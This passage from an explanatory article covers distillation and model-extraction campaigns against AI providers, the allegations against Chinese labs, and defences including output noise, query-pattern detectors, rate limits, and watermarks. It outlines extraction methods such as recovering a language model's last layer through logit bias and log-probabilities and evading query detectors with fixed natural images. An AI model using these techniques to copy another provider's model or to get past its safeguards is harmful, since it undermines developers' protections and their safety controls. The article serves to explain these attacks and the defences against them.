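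OpenAI followed on 30 September with a report on a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it said began on 1 July. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but could not determine whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Anthropic had by then also accused Alibaba, according to the same article.

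In late October, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

These remain allegations. Anthropic said it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests, in some cases with support from other firms, but outsiders can't check that data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argues that distillation undermines restrictions on chip exports to China, which it supports. OpenAI and US agencies have made similar accusations, which makes large-scale collection more plausible, though all of them may have relied partly on the same information.

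Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much a model gained from them. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek could have been more useful than a much larger number of routine coding answers, or hardly useful at all. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the developer could do.

### Is distillation just ordinary learning?

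Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and notes that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The US agencies also recognised it as a useful research method, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The training works the same way in both cases.

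American companies may also distill one another's models. Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. He said that this was general practice among AI companies, and when asked if that meant yes, he answered "Partly", according to a report quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026). Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where industry-standard practice begins in its coverage of Anthropic's accusations.

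The disagreement is therefore mostly about permission. AI developers have trained models on books and websites without asking the writers, and have argued that this is lawful. A critic can ask why it should be worse to train on a model's answers, which the student model's developer has usually paid for. Anthropic replies that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. This strongly suggests that the access was improper, but it doesn't settle whether training on the answers is theft.

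Reuters reported in November that distillation is not illegal, while US officials had warned that some activities could be intellectual property theft. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard and said they were open to acting against such theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged Washington to let American firms use them.

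Anthropic's other objection is that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a developer can collect useful answers and discard refusals. But the developer can also train the copy to refuse dangerous requests, so the risk depends on the particular model, and Anthropic's February post gives no measurements.

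### Robust models are just as easy to copy

Adversarial training changes a model's answers, and extraction copies whatever answers the model gives. In the two-feature example, the true label is 1 when a is greater than 0.5. A defender could replace the flawed model with one that is always right, whose logit is 4a − 2. With the same three queries, the thief would recover the weights 4 and 0 and the constant −2, and would have a better model than before.

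A model that abstains from answering unfamiliar inputs would reject many of the meaningless queries used in data-free extraction. It would not stop an attacker who sends ordinary photographs, as Jagielski and colleagues did.

Copying is hard to prevent because copiers and customers both want accurate, detailed answers. A defence must either tell the two groups apart or make the answers less useful for training a copy without making them much less useful to customers.

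### Giving less detailed or altered answers

Returning fewer probabilities may do little to hinder copying. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of the Instagram-trained classifier were about as accurate when they received only its five highest probabilities as when they received all 1,000. Returning only a label blocks their method for recovering parameters, which needs precise numbers, but not their methods based on training.

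Labels alone can reveal a simple model's boundary. In the original two-feature model, the predicted class changes at a = 0.5 when b is 0, and at b = −1 when a is 0. An attacker can find each point to within about a millionth by halving an interval some 20 times. Two points determine the boundary, so the attack takes about 40 queries instead of the original three. The copy gives the right label almost everywhere, but its probabilities may be wrong. Returning only labels also hurts customers, who can't tell which predictions to check without the probabilities.

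The attack on language models' last layers depended on particular features of the service, so providers could hinder it more easily. Google and OpenAI changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers estimated that the attack is about ten times cheaper when a user can combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, so a provider could hinder it by forbidding the combination. Removing the logit bias altogether would stop the attack, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control.

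A provider can also alter its model's answers. If it adds fresh random noise to each one, an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Carlini and colleagues proposed a more specific defense, which adds fake dimensions to the last layer whose effect is too small to matter to users. They made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024.

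In 2019, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues proposed changing the probabilities a classifier returns so that they disrupt the training of a copy. In their best case, this increased the copy's error rate 85-fold with little effect on ordinary users. But if the top label stays correct, the attacker can discard the probabilities and train on the labels alone. The defender can change the labels too, but then users get wrong answers.

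None of this prevents a developer from training on a language model's text, which is what customers pay for. The main exception is hiding the model's reasoning. Customers can still use the final answer, but they are less able to check how the model reached it.

### Detecting and limiting copiers

In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues presented PRADA, a detector that measures the distances between an account's queries. These distances roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary users, but not for the synthetic queries of known extraction attacks. PRADA detected all the attacks they tested without a false alarm. However, Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attack using a fixed set of natural pictures avoids detectors of this kind, because its queries do not depend on earlier answers. Carlini and colleagues also warn that such detectors are often vulnerable to attack.

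Language model providers can look for signs of copying across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for data analysis that looks harmless on its own. If hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, that suggests someone is collecting training data. The company reported that it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

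Query limits on each account can restrict ordinary users and still miss some attacks. Anthropic's February figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in ordinary use. A limit would make a data-free attack with 20 million queries much harder, but not a MixMatch attack with 250. For the last-layer attack, Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how often anyone could use a logit bias on the same prompt. The provider would have to pool all its users' queries to enforce this, which would reduce their privacy somewhat.

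The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says Anthropic reported on 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The safeguards control how reasoning data moves between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalise repeated attempts with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

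These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it can count only the extraction it detects. The remaining data could still be useful. If copiers had been collecting 10 million reasoning transcripts, a reduction of 90% to 99% would leave between 100,000 and 1 million. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1. Copiers can also move to another company's model, which is one reason Anthropic shares information with other developers and cloud providers.

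### Can an owner prove that a model is a copy?

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want evidence of it. One method, which Yossi Adi and colleagues described in 2018, is to train a classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of unusual pictures. With ten classes, a suspect model that was unrelated to the original would match each chosen label about 10% of the time. The probability that it would match at least 10 of 20 is about 7 in a million, assuming the matches are independent.

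This watermark works well if someone steals the model file, but a copy trained on the model's answers may never learn the secret labels, because the copier is unlikely to send the model the secret pictures. In 2020, Hengrui Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to use the same internal features for watermarked and ordinary pictures, so that a copy would be more likely to learn both. They could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after sending it fewer than 100 queries. The watermark lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

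An owner can also test for a stolen copy without a watermark. A model usually treats its training examples slightly differently from new ones, for instance by placing them further from the boundaries between classes, and a copy may inherit this difference. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in 2021 that an owner could use this difference to identify a stolen model with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples. But Sebastian Szyller and colleagues later found that the test could wrongly identify a model as stolen if its developer had independently collected similar data.

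An owner can also watermark a language model's text. Before each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 7, so 130 would be very unlikely by chance. Readers may not notice this preference, but a model trained on enough of the text may learn it.

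Tom Sander and colleagues tested this in 2024. They could detect watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of a model's training text, with a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 that the result was due to chance. The result applies to models whose parameters are public, including many of the Chinese models in dispute. A copier could weaken the evidence by rewording the text before training.

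Zhao and colleagues note that some language models resemble a commercial model in style or even identify themselves as that model. This is weaker evidence than a watermark, because the web now contains many responses from popular models, and a developer could collect them by accident.
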